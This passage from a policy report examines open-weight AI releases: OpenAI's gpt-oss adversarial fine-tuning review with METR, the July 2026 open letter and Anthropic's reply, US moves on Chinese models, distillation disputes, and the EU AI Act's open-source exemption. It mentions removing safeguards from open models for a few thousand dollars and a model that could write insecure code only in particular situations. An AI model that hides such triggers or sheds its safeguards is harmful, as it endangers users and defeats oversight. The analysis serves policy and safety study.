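METR's role was also narrow. OpenAI considered only recommendations that its staff could carry out within 14 business days, and did not ask METR whether releasing the weights was a good idea. The review did not cover an attacker with more resources than the study assumed, or a biology start-up that greatly improved the model for legitimate work and then published the result. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account. At OpenAI's request, METR removed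 a reference to differences between a confidential draft of the study and the final version, but did not change its conclusions.

Even so, OpenAI tested for the most important difference between an open and a closed model. Zvi Mowshowitz observed in *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News* that developers of open models had historically ignored such dangers.

### Whether the test could have stopped the release

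In March 2025, OpenAI announced that it planned to release an open model, and it later aimed for June. Altman then postponed the release because of "something unexpected and quite amazing" in the research, as Tech.co's *OpenAI Delays Open-Weight AI Model for 'Something Amazing'* reported. On July 11, days before the new date, he postponed it again to run more safety tests. He explained that once weights are out, "they can't be pulled back", according to BGR's *OpenAI's Open ChatGPT Model Has Been Delayed Again*. He gave no new date, but OpenAI released the models less than four weeks later.

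The second delay shows that OpenAI was willing to accept some embarrassment and lost time for safety testing. The study could also have produced an unwelcome result, because the team looked for one using OpenAI's best training methods. A High result would have put pressure on OpenAI to weaken the model, release only the smaller one or cancel the release.

But choosing a second-tier model, which protected OpenAI's sales, also made it unlikely that the test would stop the release. The model's closest paid equivalent was o4-mini, and even the stronger o3 was already below High. According to METR, OpenAI had also tried the harmful training on o4-mini before the reviewers made their recommendations, so its staff had an early indication of what to expect.

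Because OpenAI did not publish its thresholds, outsiders cannot tell how much worse the results would have had to be to stop the release. They also cannot tell whether OpenAI would have kept to its thresholds after announcing the model, arranging for companies to host it and presenting the release as good for American leadership. The case is good evidence that OpenAI took the risk of modification seriously, but weak evidence that risk determined which model it released.

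A stronger successor to gpt-oss would be harder to release safely. Wallace and colleagues warned that even small open models might eventually reach High, and that developers would then need new safety methods to release them. In September 2026, OpenAI rated its closed model GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level, because it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human guidance (*Path to Astra*, 2026). Publishing Astra's weights would be dangerous by OpenAI's own standards and would also destroy much of the company's income.

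### Google's Gemma and Anthropic's Claude

Like OpenAI, Google sells access to its closed models, Gemini, and releases the weights of smaller models, Gemma. It builds Gemma with research and technology from Gemini. The first Gemma models, released in February 2024, had about 2 billion and 7 billion weights. They were small enough to run on a personal computer and posed little threat to sales of Gemini.

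Google's cloud, advertising and Android businesses could benefit from free models, which fits Habibi's finding about large technology firms. But Google still keeps its best models closed, so those benefits have not been enough for it to give up selling access. Wallace and colleagues note that Google reported how often the first Gemma models refused unsafe requests as released, but not how often they refused after being modified.

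Anthropic keeps all its Claude models closed and emphasizes safety. Forbes said Anthropic did not sign the July 2026 letter because of commercial interests, according to IT之家's *谷歌、AMD、Cloudflare等公司加入，签署支持AI开源模型发展公开信组织增至50家* (2026). Anthropic does have such interests. *25家巨头高举开源大旗，OpenAI与Anthropic为何沉默？* (吕, 2026) argues that the near-trillion-dollar valuations Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking depended on closed frontier models and expensive API access.

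OpenAI also sells access to its models and still released gpt-oss, so protecting income from its best models cannot fully explain why Anthropic releases no open-weight models. Anthropic could publish the weights of an old Claude model that is weaker than the free alternatives and probably lose few sales. It may choose not to because of safety concerns, because it expects little benefit, or because it wants to avoid revealing how it designs its models. The safety argument would be weakest for a Claude model clearly less capable than Kimi K3.1 Pro, which anyone can already download.

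## The July 2026 open letter: arguments for openness in American policy

On July 24, 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 other companies and groups published an open letter asking the US government not to restrict open-weight models. Anthropic did not sign it, and three days later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a reply. Both sides argued about safety, competition and the national interest, and both stood to gain from the policies they favored.

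### American policy before and after Kimi K3

The Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) reviewed open-weight models in July 2024. It found too little evidence of marginal risk to justify restrictions, but recommended that the government keep monitoring the models and prepare to act if the evidence changed.

California's legislature was then debating SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm from models that cost more than $100 million to train. Meta and other critics argued that firms would stop publishing weights if courts could hold them responsible for what other people did with modified copies. Legislators narrowed the bill, for instance by no longer requiring developers to be able to shut down copies they didn't control. Anthropic then judged that the bill's benefits probably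 outweighed its drawbacks, while OpenAI opposed it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration encouraged open models, partly because they could become global standards based on American values. It left the decision to release a model to the developer. But a year later, most of the best open models were Chinese, and one of them, Kimi K3, was nearly as capable as the best American models.

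Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that officials had already considered four measures against Chinese models in 2025:

- adding Chinese AI labs to the Entity List, a trade blacklist, which would effectively cut off American access without a license;
- publishing a security advisory to discourage companies from using the models;
- letting American companies host the models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches;
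- using the government's supply-chain powers against the models.

Officials who feared slowing innovation stopped all four. Some of those officials had left by July 2026, and Kimi K3 revived the idea of a ban. Tom's Hardware noted that a ban would be hard to enforce because anyone can download the files. People could still download Zhipu's GLM even though the company was already on the Entity List.

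The government has not restricted open-weight models since then. In August, the White House adopted a framework that lets developers submit closed models for review before release. The framework explicitly exempts released open models, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). In November, officials discussed requiring companies to disclose on their websites which Chinese models they use. AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) reported that the officials had stopped short of restricting or punishing Chinese AI companies.

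The Republican chairmen of two House committees have proposed going further. In a report on Chinese models published on November 20, they recommended barring the models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure (Smalley 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). In December, the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, was still urging lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models (Dille 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

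### Who signed, and what they sell

The first version of the letter had 25 signatories. Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, pointed out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were missing and would gain most from a crackdown. OpenAI and Google had signed by July 27, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). By then 77 organizations had signed, PPC Land reported. Microsoft's copy of *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) now lists more than 250, including Amazon, OpenAI and Google but not Anthropic.

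The table sorts some of them by the business that open weights affect most.

| Business | Examples | Likely gain from open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and computers | Nvidia, AMD, Intel, Dell | More customers buy hardware to run models |
| Cloud computing and hosting | Amazon, Microsoft, CoreWeave, Together AI | They can host models that others paid to train |
| Software and services | Databricks, ServiceNow, DoorDash, Uber | AI costs them less |
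| Security products | CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks, Zscaler | They can build defenses on the models |
| Open-weight models | Meta, Mistral, Reflection | They can keep releasing models |
| Access to closed models | OpenAI, Google | Their smaller open models can attract customers |
| Investment in start-ups | Andreessen Horowitz, Y Combinator | Their start-ups have lower costs |
| Nonprofit work | EleutherAI, Mozilla, the Linux Foundation | Openness is part of their mission |

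Most of the companies sell something that people use with a model, or buy AI themselves, as the complement account predicts. Some have a direct stake in Chinese models. DoorDash sends some internal tasks to Kimi, and SpaceX bought the maker of Cursor, a coding tool with a model built on Kimi.

OpenAI's signature is more surprising. Two days before the letter, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. But the letter only opposes restrictions and does not commit anyone to publishing a model, so OpenAI could sign it, keep selling access to its best models and remain free to release weaker ones.

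The pattern has exceptions. Thinking Machines, which released Inkling and sells fine-tuning for open models, is not on the list, and neither is Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's Qwen. They may be missing only because nobody asked them to sign.

### Access, competition and customer control

The signatories argue that open weights let start-ups, universities and public institutions build on advanced AI without training a model or paying frontier prices for every task. American companies' use of open models supports this. Airbnb uses Qwen for its customer service agent, and Thomson Reuters runs a version of Qwen that it substantially retrained. According to AsiaOne, a US government website used an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House adviser, told Axios that losing access to Chinese models would be a big problem for research.

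The two chairmen object that cheap access may not last. In their report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China, they compare Chinese models to the network equipment that Huawei and ZTE sold cheaply in the United States. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion program to replace that equipment. The chairmen also write that Chinese developers are taking heavy losses with state support, and that new licenses already require some large customers to negotiate separate agreements.

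However, a company that has downloaded a model can keep using it even if the developer raises its prices. The chairmen also write that replacing a model can take months, whereas removing foreign equipment took years. Dependence is riskier for a company that needs each new version, because the developer can change the terms for new versions or stop publishing them.

The signatories also argue that open weights increase competition among clouds, chips, applications and services, as well as among model developers. The low prices of open-weight models on OpenRouter in 2025 support this argument. Amodei agrees that open weights strengthen competition for at least some uses. This part of the letter is not purely self-serving, because Nvidia would gain little from more competition among chip makers.

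But free models can also drive out competitors. Hedlin (2026) notes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that some American open-weight developers struggle to raise money because investors doubt that a free product will be profitable. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, told Smalley that China was using state policy and capital to kill competition.

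A company that sells below cost usually needs to raise its prices later. A permissive license makes this difficult, because other hosts can keep offering the old model cheaply. The licenses for Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max do not give large hosts that freedom. Competition therefore depends on the license as well as the release of the weights, but the signatories do not discuss licenses.

Customers also gain control, because they can keep their data, adapt a model and move it to another supplier. Airbnb told Reuters that it runs Chinese models only through approved US-based providers, which keep its data separate. Representative John Moolenaar, one of the two chairmen, replied that risks remain even when a company runs a model on its own infrastructure. For example, a model could write insecure code in particular situations that ordinary tests might miss.

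A customer can examine and retrain an open model much more freely than a closed one. But few customers have the skill to find a hidden flaw, and some may not know which model is inside the software they buy. The chairmen propose an AI bill of materials, a list of the models a product contains. This would help customers avoid models they distrust without preventing anyone from using open weights.

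### Defense against attackers

The signatories write that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need comparably capable models to detect and respond to attacks. Hugging Face's experience in July supports this, since closed models refused to help the company but GLM helped.

In late September and early October, however, someone broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. According to public reports cited by the House Homeland Security Committee, the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. Two incidents are too few to show whether open models help attackers or defenders more overall. Computer security depends heavily on how quickly people repair their systems, and a small hospital may take months to fix a flaw that an attacker can exploit within hours.

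A stronger objection is that defenders can have capable models without everyone else having them. OpenAI wants to get the most powerful tools to cyber defenders, and a company that sells access can check who those defenders are. But Hugging Face needed help urgently and could not get it from closed models. Open weights are a useful backup in such cases, at least until closed developers can recognize legitimate defenders quickly and reliably.

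The signatories discuss only computer security here, but Amodei's main counterexample is biology. In the post setting out Anthropic's position, he worries that capable models could help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon using widely available materials. He writes that developing and distributing a defense would take years even in the best case, citing Operation Warp Speed, the US program for COVID-19 vaccines. Giving defenders the same model would not remove this delay.

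### Outside scrutiny

The letter also presents openness as a possible path to safer AI. It argues that outsiders can study an open model's behavior, find its weaknesses and develop safeguards. It also argues that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. Research on DeepSeek's R1 supports the claim that outsiders can study open models. GPT-4o's harmful update in 2025 partly supports the claim about closed models' failures, although outside testers detected that problem without the weights.

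The signatories compare open-weight models with open-source software, where many people look for flaws and fix them. The comparison works well when a flaw harms the software's user, who then wants it fixed. It works poorly for misuse, because someone who wants help with a weapon has no reason to replace an unsafe model with a safer one.

Scrutiny can still make later models safer. A researcher who learns how attackers remove safeguards from one open model may find a way to make the next one more resistant. Amodei doubts that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, but he mentions research by Anthropic and AE Studio that might improve the safety of open-weight models. Later models benefit only if developers use such findings before releasing them.

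### Rivalry with China

The signatories never name China, but they want the United States to lead in open AI and warn that premature restrictions could drive innovation overseas. The three most used models on OpenRouter in October 2026 were Chinese. Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) argues that Chinese models can reshape the global AI order without beating OpenAI or Anthropic, as long as they are useful, available and widely adopted.

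Hedlin argues that if American companies abandoned open weights, other countries would keep adopting Chinese models, which might have weaker safeguards. He thinks American researchers could develop better safeguards and spread them through American models. He also expects the American and Chinese governments to agree on safety rules more easily if both countries have advanced open models, because each would then be restricting its own companies.

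This argument gives the United States a stronger reason to fund open models than to leave Chinese ones unrestricted. Most of the restrictions discussed in July concerned Chinese models, and a rule could cover those while leaving Nvidia and Meta free to publish theirs. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told Axios that the best open models and the best Chinese models largely overlap. In practice, an appeal to American leadership therefore also protected American companies' access to Chinese models.

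The signatories could reply that a ban would leave customers with weaker open models or more expensive closed ones. Zuckerberg made a similar argument in August and wanted to improve American models instead. The chairmen also want an American alternative. According to the Office of Rep. Gabe Evans, a bill that passed the House Energy and Commerce Committee would direct the Commerce Department to promote American open models and assess the risks of models from foreign adversaries.

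Hedlin proposes that the government promise to pay developers for open models that meet set standards of performance and safety. He thinks this would cost tens of billions of dollars. Such a program could influence safety more directly than a general defense of openness, because the government would not pay a developer whose model failed the safety standard.

The main threat Amodei sees from China is that an authoritarian government could use superior AI to gain permanent military superiority or repress its own people. He considers open weights nearly irrelevant to this threat because the government could use a model it never published. His point weakens the case for banning Chinese open models, but it also means that releasing more American models would not remove the threat.

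### The dispute over distillation

Distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, can make catching up with a leading model cheaper. In July 2026, US officials accused Moonshot of using it to copy Anthropic's Fable model. Earlier that year, Anthropic had accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese labs of illicitly extracting capabilities from Claude (Malay Mail, 2026), and OpenAI had warned lawmakers that DeepSeek was targeting its models.

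The letter describes distillation as a normal technique, but adds that unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models "raise legitimate concerns". It asks for targeted legal and commercial measures instead of sweeping restrictions. Michael Kratsios, the president's technology adviser, made much the same distinction the week the letter came out. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) quotes him defending legitimate distillation and calling covert, industrial-scale copying unacceptable. Amodei agrees with the letter on this point too.

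The apparent agreement does not settle how to prove a violation. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's co-founder, said in July that it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had copied GPT. The chairmen later wrote that federal investigations had found major Chinese developers using proxy networks and fraudulent accounts. This conduct is easier to prohibit than distillation itself, and it is equally wrong whether the resulting model is open or closed.

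Some supporters of open models fear that a broad rule would also catch developers who did nothing wrong. Thinking Machines trained Inkling partly on data from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. If a court found that Moonshot had copied an American model to make its own, the legal position of American companies that had trained on Kimi's answers would be unclear. A rule against fake accounts would avoid this problem, but a rule against models that learned from stolen answers might not.

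Zuckerberg goes further than the letter in his August essay. He defends the principle that people can learn from anything they can observe, and says the United States cannot lead in open models if it restricts distillation. Unrestricted distillation would help Meta, which gives away models and wants to catch up with competitors. OpenAI and Anthropic have the opposite interest, because copying reduces the value of what they sell. As a compromise, Hedlin suggests that closed developers sell American open-weight developers the right to distill their models.

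A developer that trains its model cheaply by distilling a rival's has less money to recover, so it can more easily afford to give the model away. That release may reduce what the original developer can charge. According to Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026), distillation could also undercut American limits on chip sales to China by letting Chinese developers draw on their rivals' work.

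If the government tightened both, Chinese releases would probably slow. Moonshot expects the usual six months between its major models to become a year or more if it loses all access to overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Habibi's finding about firms with a large lead suggests that American developers would also have less reason to publish their own models if they no longer faced strong free rivals.

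### What the letter concedes

The signatories admit that open weights carry "real and distinct risks". Once a developer publishes the weights, it loses control of them, and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. The signatories do not say how easily people can remove safeguards. The chairmen estimate that removing them from Zhipu's model would cost a few thousand dollars in computing.

The letter also lacks a standard for deciding when a model would be too dangerous to publish. Its signatories favor protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". This is reasonable for most products, because a company can recall them after the first injuries. But open weights can't be withdrawn after release, so a government that waited for a serious harm could restrict only later models. That might be enough for fraud, but it would be a poor approach to biological weapons.

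The government could require testing before release for the few models with dangerous capabilities, without banning open weights as a category. The letter neither proposes nor clearly rejects such a requirement.

### Anthropic's position and its interests

Amodei wrote that Anthropic has never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He also argued that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would not stop misuse, because criminals are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. Instead, Anthropic supports three measures:

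- keeping powerful chips and chipmaking equipment from China, and stopping smuggling;
- acting against industrial-scale distillation;
- requiring safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, before release.

All three could help Anthropic commercially. The first two would slow competitors that offer cheaper models. The third could affect open developers more, since a closed developer can reduce risk with filters and account checks that don't work on downloaded copies.

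The law firm Mishcon de Reya (2026) considers Anthropic's concerns about cyberattacks credible but warns that restricting access may favor large AI companies and would not stop sophisticated attackers.

David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, accused the leading closed labs of wanting the government to eliminate their open competitors. An unnamed source told Axios that every three to five months, leading labs or their allies had brought officials an idea for banning open models. The source did not name the labs, so the account does not disprove Anthropic's denial.

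Anthropic has also supported rules that would cost it money. It endorsed a Massachusetts bill that required independent testing every six months and let the state seek civil penalties, while OpenAI endorsed a version without those provisions. Anthropic's support for such rules is better evidence of concern about risk than a statement would be, although a rich company can afford them more easily than a small competitor.

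*Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, an article on the website Just Security, similarly proposes testing every model for cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks and allowing those that pass into the American market. For open-weight models, this would work only if it prevented publication, because criminals could still download a model that was kept off the market. The United States cannot easily stop a Chinese company from publishing a model that fails the tests. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to be effective. He thinks China might cooperate on biological weapons because they would endanger it too.

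### Why an interested argument may still be right

A company's interest explains why it makes an argument, but does not make the argument false. Its support is weak evidence, though, if it would probably have made the argument either way. Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and an interested company would endorse it 95% of the time if it were true and 90% of the time if it were false. The company's endorsement should raise confidence in the claim only from 50% to 95 / (95 + 90), or about 51%. An endorsement from an independent expert who would give it 60% of the time if the claim were true and 20% if it were false should raise confidence to 75%.

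These numbers are invented, but they show why a long list of signatories adds little to the case for a policy when most of them would gain from it. The evidence they cite can still be good, because prices on OpenRouter and the danger of a virus don't depend on who reports them.

Some supporters of openness have no AI product to sell. Fight for the Future (2026), a digital rights group that campaigns against Meta's business model, agreed with Zuckerberg that people need capable open AI. Its lawyer Matt Lane argued that people must be able to understand systems that others might use to manipulate, profile or cheat them. The group has strong views about corporate power, so it is not neutral, but it does not profit from cheaper models. Its support is most useful as evidence about concentration of power, and is little help in judging whether a particular model would help someone make a weapon.

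### Zuckerberg's balance of power

In his August essay, Zuckerberg made a more ambitious case than the letter, arguing that wide distribution is the foundation of safety. His argument has four main steps:

1. People have conflicting values, so no single superintelligent AI could serve everyone well.
2. A person, company or government with much stronger AI than everyone else could dominate them.
3. If everyone has strong AI, people and institutions can check one another.
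4. Police and armies have more computing power than criminals, so they can get more out of the same models.

He illustrates the third step with lawyers. One person with a superintelligent lawyer would have an unfair advantage in court, but justice would be fairer if everyone had one. The example works because a court has a judge, common rules and a chance to appeal. But an attacker does not have to follow any rules, and the victims may have no chance to respond.

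A balance between attackers and defenders is also not enough when a single successful attack causes enormous harm. If a million people can use a model, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of carrying out a catastrophic attack, the chance of at least one attack is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, or about 63%. Better defenses that stop 99% of attacks would reduce that chance to about 1%, but giving the model to 100 times as many people would raise it back to 63%. Wider distribution is safer only if it improves defenses faster than it adds potential attackers.

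That may happen in computer security, where a repair can protect millions of machines, but biology is harder. Zuckerberg argues that bad actors have been able to make harmful compounds for decades but have rarely caused a significant problem. But if lack of skill was one of the reasons, the past is a poor guide to what will happen when AI supplies it. He suggests adjusting the strategy if harmful examples emerge, but nobody could then recall the released weights.

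He also proposes tighter control of dangerous materials and faster approval of treatments. Both would reduce the risk from open and closed models. If governments had already shown that these measures worked, the case for releasing capable biology models would be stronger.

Equal access to a model does not produce equal power. Someone with a thousand times as much computing power can run a thousand times as many copies. Zuckerberg relies on this advantage when he argues that the police can stay ahead of criminals, but it also lets a government or large company stay ahead of ordinary people. His argument requires the state to be strong enough to stop attackers and individuals to be strong enough to resist the state, and publishing weights cannot guarantee both.

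Zuckerberg himself accepts some delay. He wants labs to give the government unfinished versions of new models so that it can protect critical systems, and he says the government may need some period of advantage. This is a sensible safeguard, but by proposing it he concedes that giving everyone a capability at the same time is not always safest.

His strongest point is that if one company secretly used an unreleased model far more capable than anyone else's, outsiders could neither examine it nor defend themselves with something similar. Distributing AI more widely would reduce that danger. But Meta could do so by giving everyone a free app while keeping the weights, which would leave Meta in control of what the AI does and who can use it.

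Lane objected to this kind of dependence. He suspected Zuckerberg of following Google's approach to Android, using free software to win the market and then adding parts that only Meta controls. Even if the software were fully open, he argued, people would lose if everyone who used AI ran a system that Meta designed. A real balance of power would need several independent developers, and enough affordable computing for people to run their models without depending on any one company.

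## The European Union's exemption for open-source models

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, exempts developers of some open-source models from part of its rules. To qualify, a developer must release the model under a license with few restrictions and must not charge for the model itself. Nvidia, which makes its money from chips, can meet these conditions more easily than Moonshot, which depends on income from its models.

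### Which duties the exemption lifts

Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* lists four open-source exemptions in the Act. Two cover general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. The main one is in *Article 53*. The table shows what the Act requires of developers that put a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based.

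| Duty | Ordinary model | Open-source model | Model with systemic risk, open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documents, including test results, for regulators | Yes | No | Yes |
| Give documents to companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a policy for obeying copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
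| Publish a summary of the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Test for systemic risks and reduce them | No | No | Yes |
| Report serious incidents and protect the model from cyberattacks | No | No | Yes |

Lawmakers exempted open-source models because they thought these models could help research, innovation and economic growth. They also thought a developer that publishes its weights, along with information about the model's design and use, is already being transparent. *Recital 104*, in the European Commission's edition of the Act, explains that the duties on training data and copyright remain because the weights reveal little about the data or whether the developer respected copyright.

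Several organizations that gain from open models asked for lighter rules while lawmakers were negotiating the Act. In July 2023, GitHub, Hugging Face, Creative Commons, EleutherAI, LAION and Open Future published a joint paper asking for requirements that open-source developers could realistically meet. GitHub belongs to Microsoft and sells tools to programmers, and Hugging Face sells computing power and services to companies that use the models it hosts. The other four are nonprofits. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French start-up Mistral, argued that the EU should regulate applications instead of the underlying models. Mistral was then known for its open-weight models, but in February 2024, soon after negotiators agreed on the Act, it launched its strongest model as a closed product.

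### Where the exemption ends

The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk. The Act's definition, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* quotes, has three parts:

- the risk comes specifically from the abilities of the most capable general-purpose models;
- it has a significant impact on the EU market, because of the model's reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society;
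- it can spread widely through the products that others build on the model.

Under *Article 51*, also in the European Commission's edition, regulators presume that a model belongs in this class if training it took more than 10^25 calculations. The Commission can also add a model based on its abilities or impact, and can change the threshold as technology improves. Lawmakers reasoned that openness alone should not excuse a developer from managing risks this large.

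A common rule of thumb puts the number of training calculations at 6 × the weights used at a time × the tokens of training data. For Inkling, the model from Thinking Machines, this gives:

6 × 41 billion × 45 trillion ≈ 1.1 × 10^25

Inkling therefore seems to be just over the threshold, and its permissive license would not exempt it. Meta reports that training the largest Llama 3.1 took 3.8 × 10^25 operations. Muse Spark Open would reach the threshold after training on about 40 trillion tokens. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, which uses only 3 billion weights at a time, would need more than 500 trillion, so it is almost certainly below the threshold.

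Training compute is only a rough measure of danger, because a developer can make a capable model with less of it by using few weights at a time or training on a stronger model's answers. The European Commission says the threshold is meant to capture models that match or exceed the most advanced ones so far. Kimi K3.1 Pro came close to the best closed models at its launch, so the Commission would have good grounds to include it even if Moonshot had used less compute. As Constantin pointed out when Meta launched Muse Spark 1.3, the exemption roughly covers only models below the frontier.

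Developers of models with systemic risk must also notify the Commission, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The duties for all general-purpose models began on August 2, 2025, and the Commission could enforce them a year later. Developers of models on the market before August 2, 2025, such as Llama 4, have until August 2027 to comply, the European Commission explains. OpenAI released gpt-oss three days after the cutoff, so this grace period does not cover it.

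The European Parliament and Council amended the Act in July 2026 through the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which left the exemption and the threshold unchanged. Its only change to the chapter on general-purpose models was to remove the Commission's power to make codes of practice generally valid throughout the EU. Developers can follow these codes to show that they comply.

The Omnibus affects some open releases through its ban on AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban covers systems designed for this purpose, as well as systems that lack adequate safeguards and foreseeably produce such material "without requiring significant technical modification". If people get around the safeguards, the developer must respond in ways that are reasonable given how it released the system. For an open-source developer, this might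 mean publishing a corrected version.

### What counts as free and open source

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out how the Commission interprets the exemption. The Commission bases its enforcement on them, but they do not bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the AI Act means.

Under the guidelines, a license must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model. It may require users to credit the developer or to share modified versions on the same terms. It may also forbid uses that seriously threaten safety, security or fundamental rights, if the restriction is proportionate and does not unfairly target particular groups. A developer may verify who downloads its model, so Meta's refusal to allow anonymous downloads of Muse Spark Open would not by itself disqualify the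 model.

The Commission gives four examples of terms that do disqualify a license:

- a limit to research or non-commercial use;
- a ban on redistributing the model;
- restrictions that begin above a certain number of users;
- a requirement to get a separate commercial license for particular uses.

A developer also loses the exemption if it charges for the model. The Commission interprets charging broadly, to include requiring companies to pay once they exceed a certain scale, requiring customers to buy support, and offering the model only on the developer's own website with paid access or advertising. Collecting users' personal data in exchange for the model also counts, unless the developer needs the data only for security.

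A developer can keep the exemption while selling optional complements to a free model, including support, extra tools and premium versions with more features. Thinking Machines can therefore sell fine-tuning of its open-weight model, and Alibaba can offer a better version of an open model on its cloud. A developer loses the exemption if it profits from the model itself.

### Four licenses compared

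The Commission has not ruled on these licenses in its guidelines, so the results below apply its general test to their terms.

| License | Main restriction | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | Separate license above 700 million monthly users | Fails |
| Muse Model License | Free commercial use for many developers, but not all | Probably fails |
| Kimi K3 | Large hosting companies need an agreement with Moonshot | Probably fails |
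| Apache 2.0 | None on who may use the model or how | Passes |

The Llama license most clearly fails to qualify for the exemption, because its limit on users is almost identical to the Commission's example of such a limit. The Llama 4 license also excluded developers in the EU, whom the Act covers, and so denied them the freedoms that the exemption requires.

The Muse license fails for the same reasons if its commercial terms make some companies pay or get permission because of their size or what they sell.

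Moonshot's limit for Kimi K3 is based on a hosting company's revenue, and the Commission's examples do not mention revenue limits. But the license requires a separate commercial agreement for a particular use, hosting, and Moonshot can charge for it. Either the required agreement or the possible charge should be enough to disqualify the license. The older Kimi K2 license is harder to judge because its name display rule is a form of credit but applies only above a certain number of users.

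Apache 2.0 meets the exemption's license requirement, and the MIT license, which DeepSeek uses, should too. The developer must also publish information about the model's design, abilities and limitations, and the model must not pose systemic risk.

### How a required level of openness affects releases

*A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025; later *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, 2025) studies how developers might respond to such rules. In the paper's game, a regulator first sets a required level of openness and a penalty for developers that fall short. Under the AI Act, the penalty would be the cost of the duties that the exemption lifts. A developer with a general-purpose model then chooses how open to make it, from 0 (closed) to 1 (fully open). Next, a specialist decides how much to improve the model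 for a particular use, and the developer and specialist share the revenue.

Let *o* be openness, *s* the model's starting performance, *f* its performance after the specialist's work and *d* the developer's share of revenue from a closed model. Revenue equals *f*. With two of the paper's values, 0.1 for the benefit of a good reputation and 0.01 for running costs, the developer earns:

(0.1*o* + *d*(1 − *o*)) × *f* − *s* × *o* − 0.01*f* × (1 − *o*) − any penalty

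The first term is the developer's share of revenue plus its gain in reputation. The second is the cost of documenting and releasing the model, and the third is the cost of running it for customers. Openness makes the model cheaper to improve, so the specialist raises its performance to:

*f* = *s* + *o* × (1 − *d*(1 − *o*) − 0.01*o*) / 2

Suppose the developer's share is 50%. The table compares a weak model with a strong one.

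| Starting performance | Required openness | Developer earns if closed, before penalty | Developer earns if it complies | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.049 | 0.046 | 0.003 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.049 | 0.034 | 0.015 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.490 | 0.237 | 0.253 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.490 | −0.150 | None works |

When the required openness is 0.2, the specialist adds about 0.06 to the performance of either model. This improves the weak model by 60% but the strong one by only 6%, so the strong model's developer gives up a lot of revenue for little improvement. The strong model is ten times as good as the weak one, but the penalty needed to make its developer comply is about 80 times as large. If the regulator demands openness of 0.5, the strong model's developer keeps the model closed and pays the penalty, or leaves the market if the penalty exceeds 0.49.

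In the full version, the two firms also bargain over their shares. For a weak model, regulation can then benefit both. If the developer met a requirement of 0.2 and its share rose to 70%, it would earn 0.062 and the specialist 0.053, compared with 0.049 and 0.050 under a closed model with equal shares. For a strong model, Qiu and colleagues find that regulation can at most move income from the developer to the specialist. They conclude that regulators should adjust their rules as models improve.

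The result for strong models depends largely on the assumption that a better model costs more to release. In the third row, this cost accounts for 0.2 of the 0.253 penalty. Without it, the strong model's developer would still need a penalty of about 0.053, while the weak model's developer would open its model to the required level voluntarily. The paper also leaves out rival developers, though free competing models reduce what a firm loses by releasing its own.

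A complement would have much the same effect as a larger gain in reputation. Nvidia might therefore comply without any penalty. Moonshot, by contrast, would have to give up its income from large hosts to avoid some paperwork, which a company that can train a model like Kimi K3 can easily afford. The exemption is most likely to change the license of a small model that earns its developer little.

### Whether the exemption rewards safer openness

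Most of the Commission's conditions have little to do with danger. If Moonshot dropped its hosting rule, more companies could sell access to Kimi K3, but the model would be no harder to misuse. Moonshot might also lose the chance to use its agreements with large hosts to require them to watch for misuse. The conditions make models cheaper to use and easier to move between suppliers, which matches the lawmakers' aim of encouraging innovation and growth.

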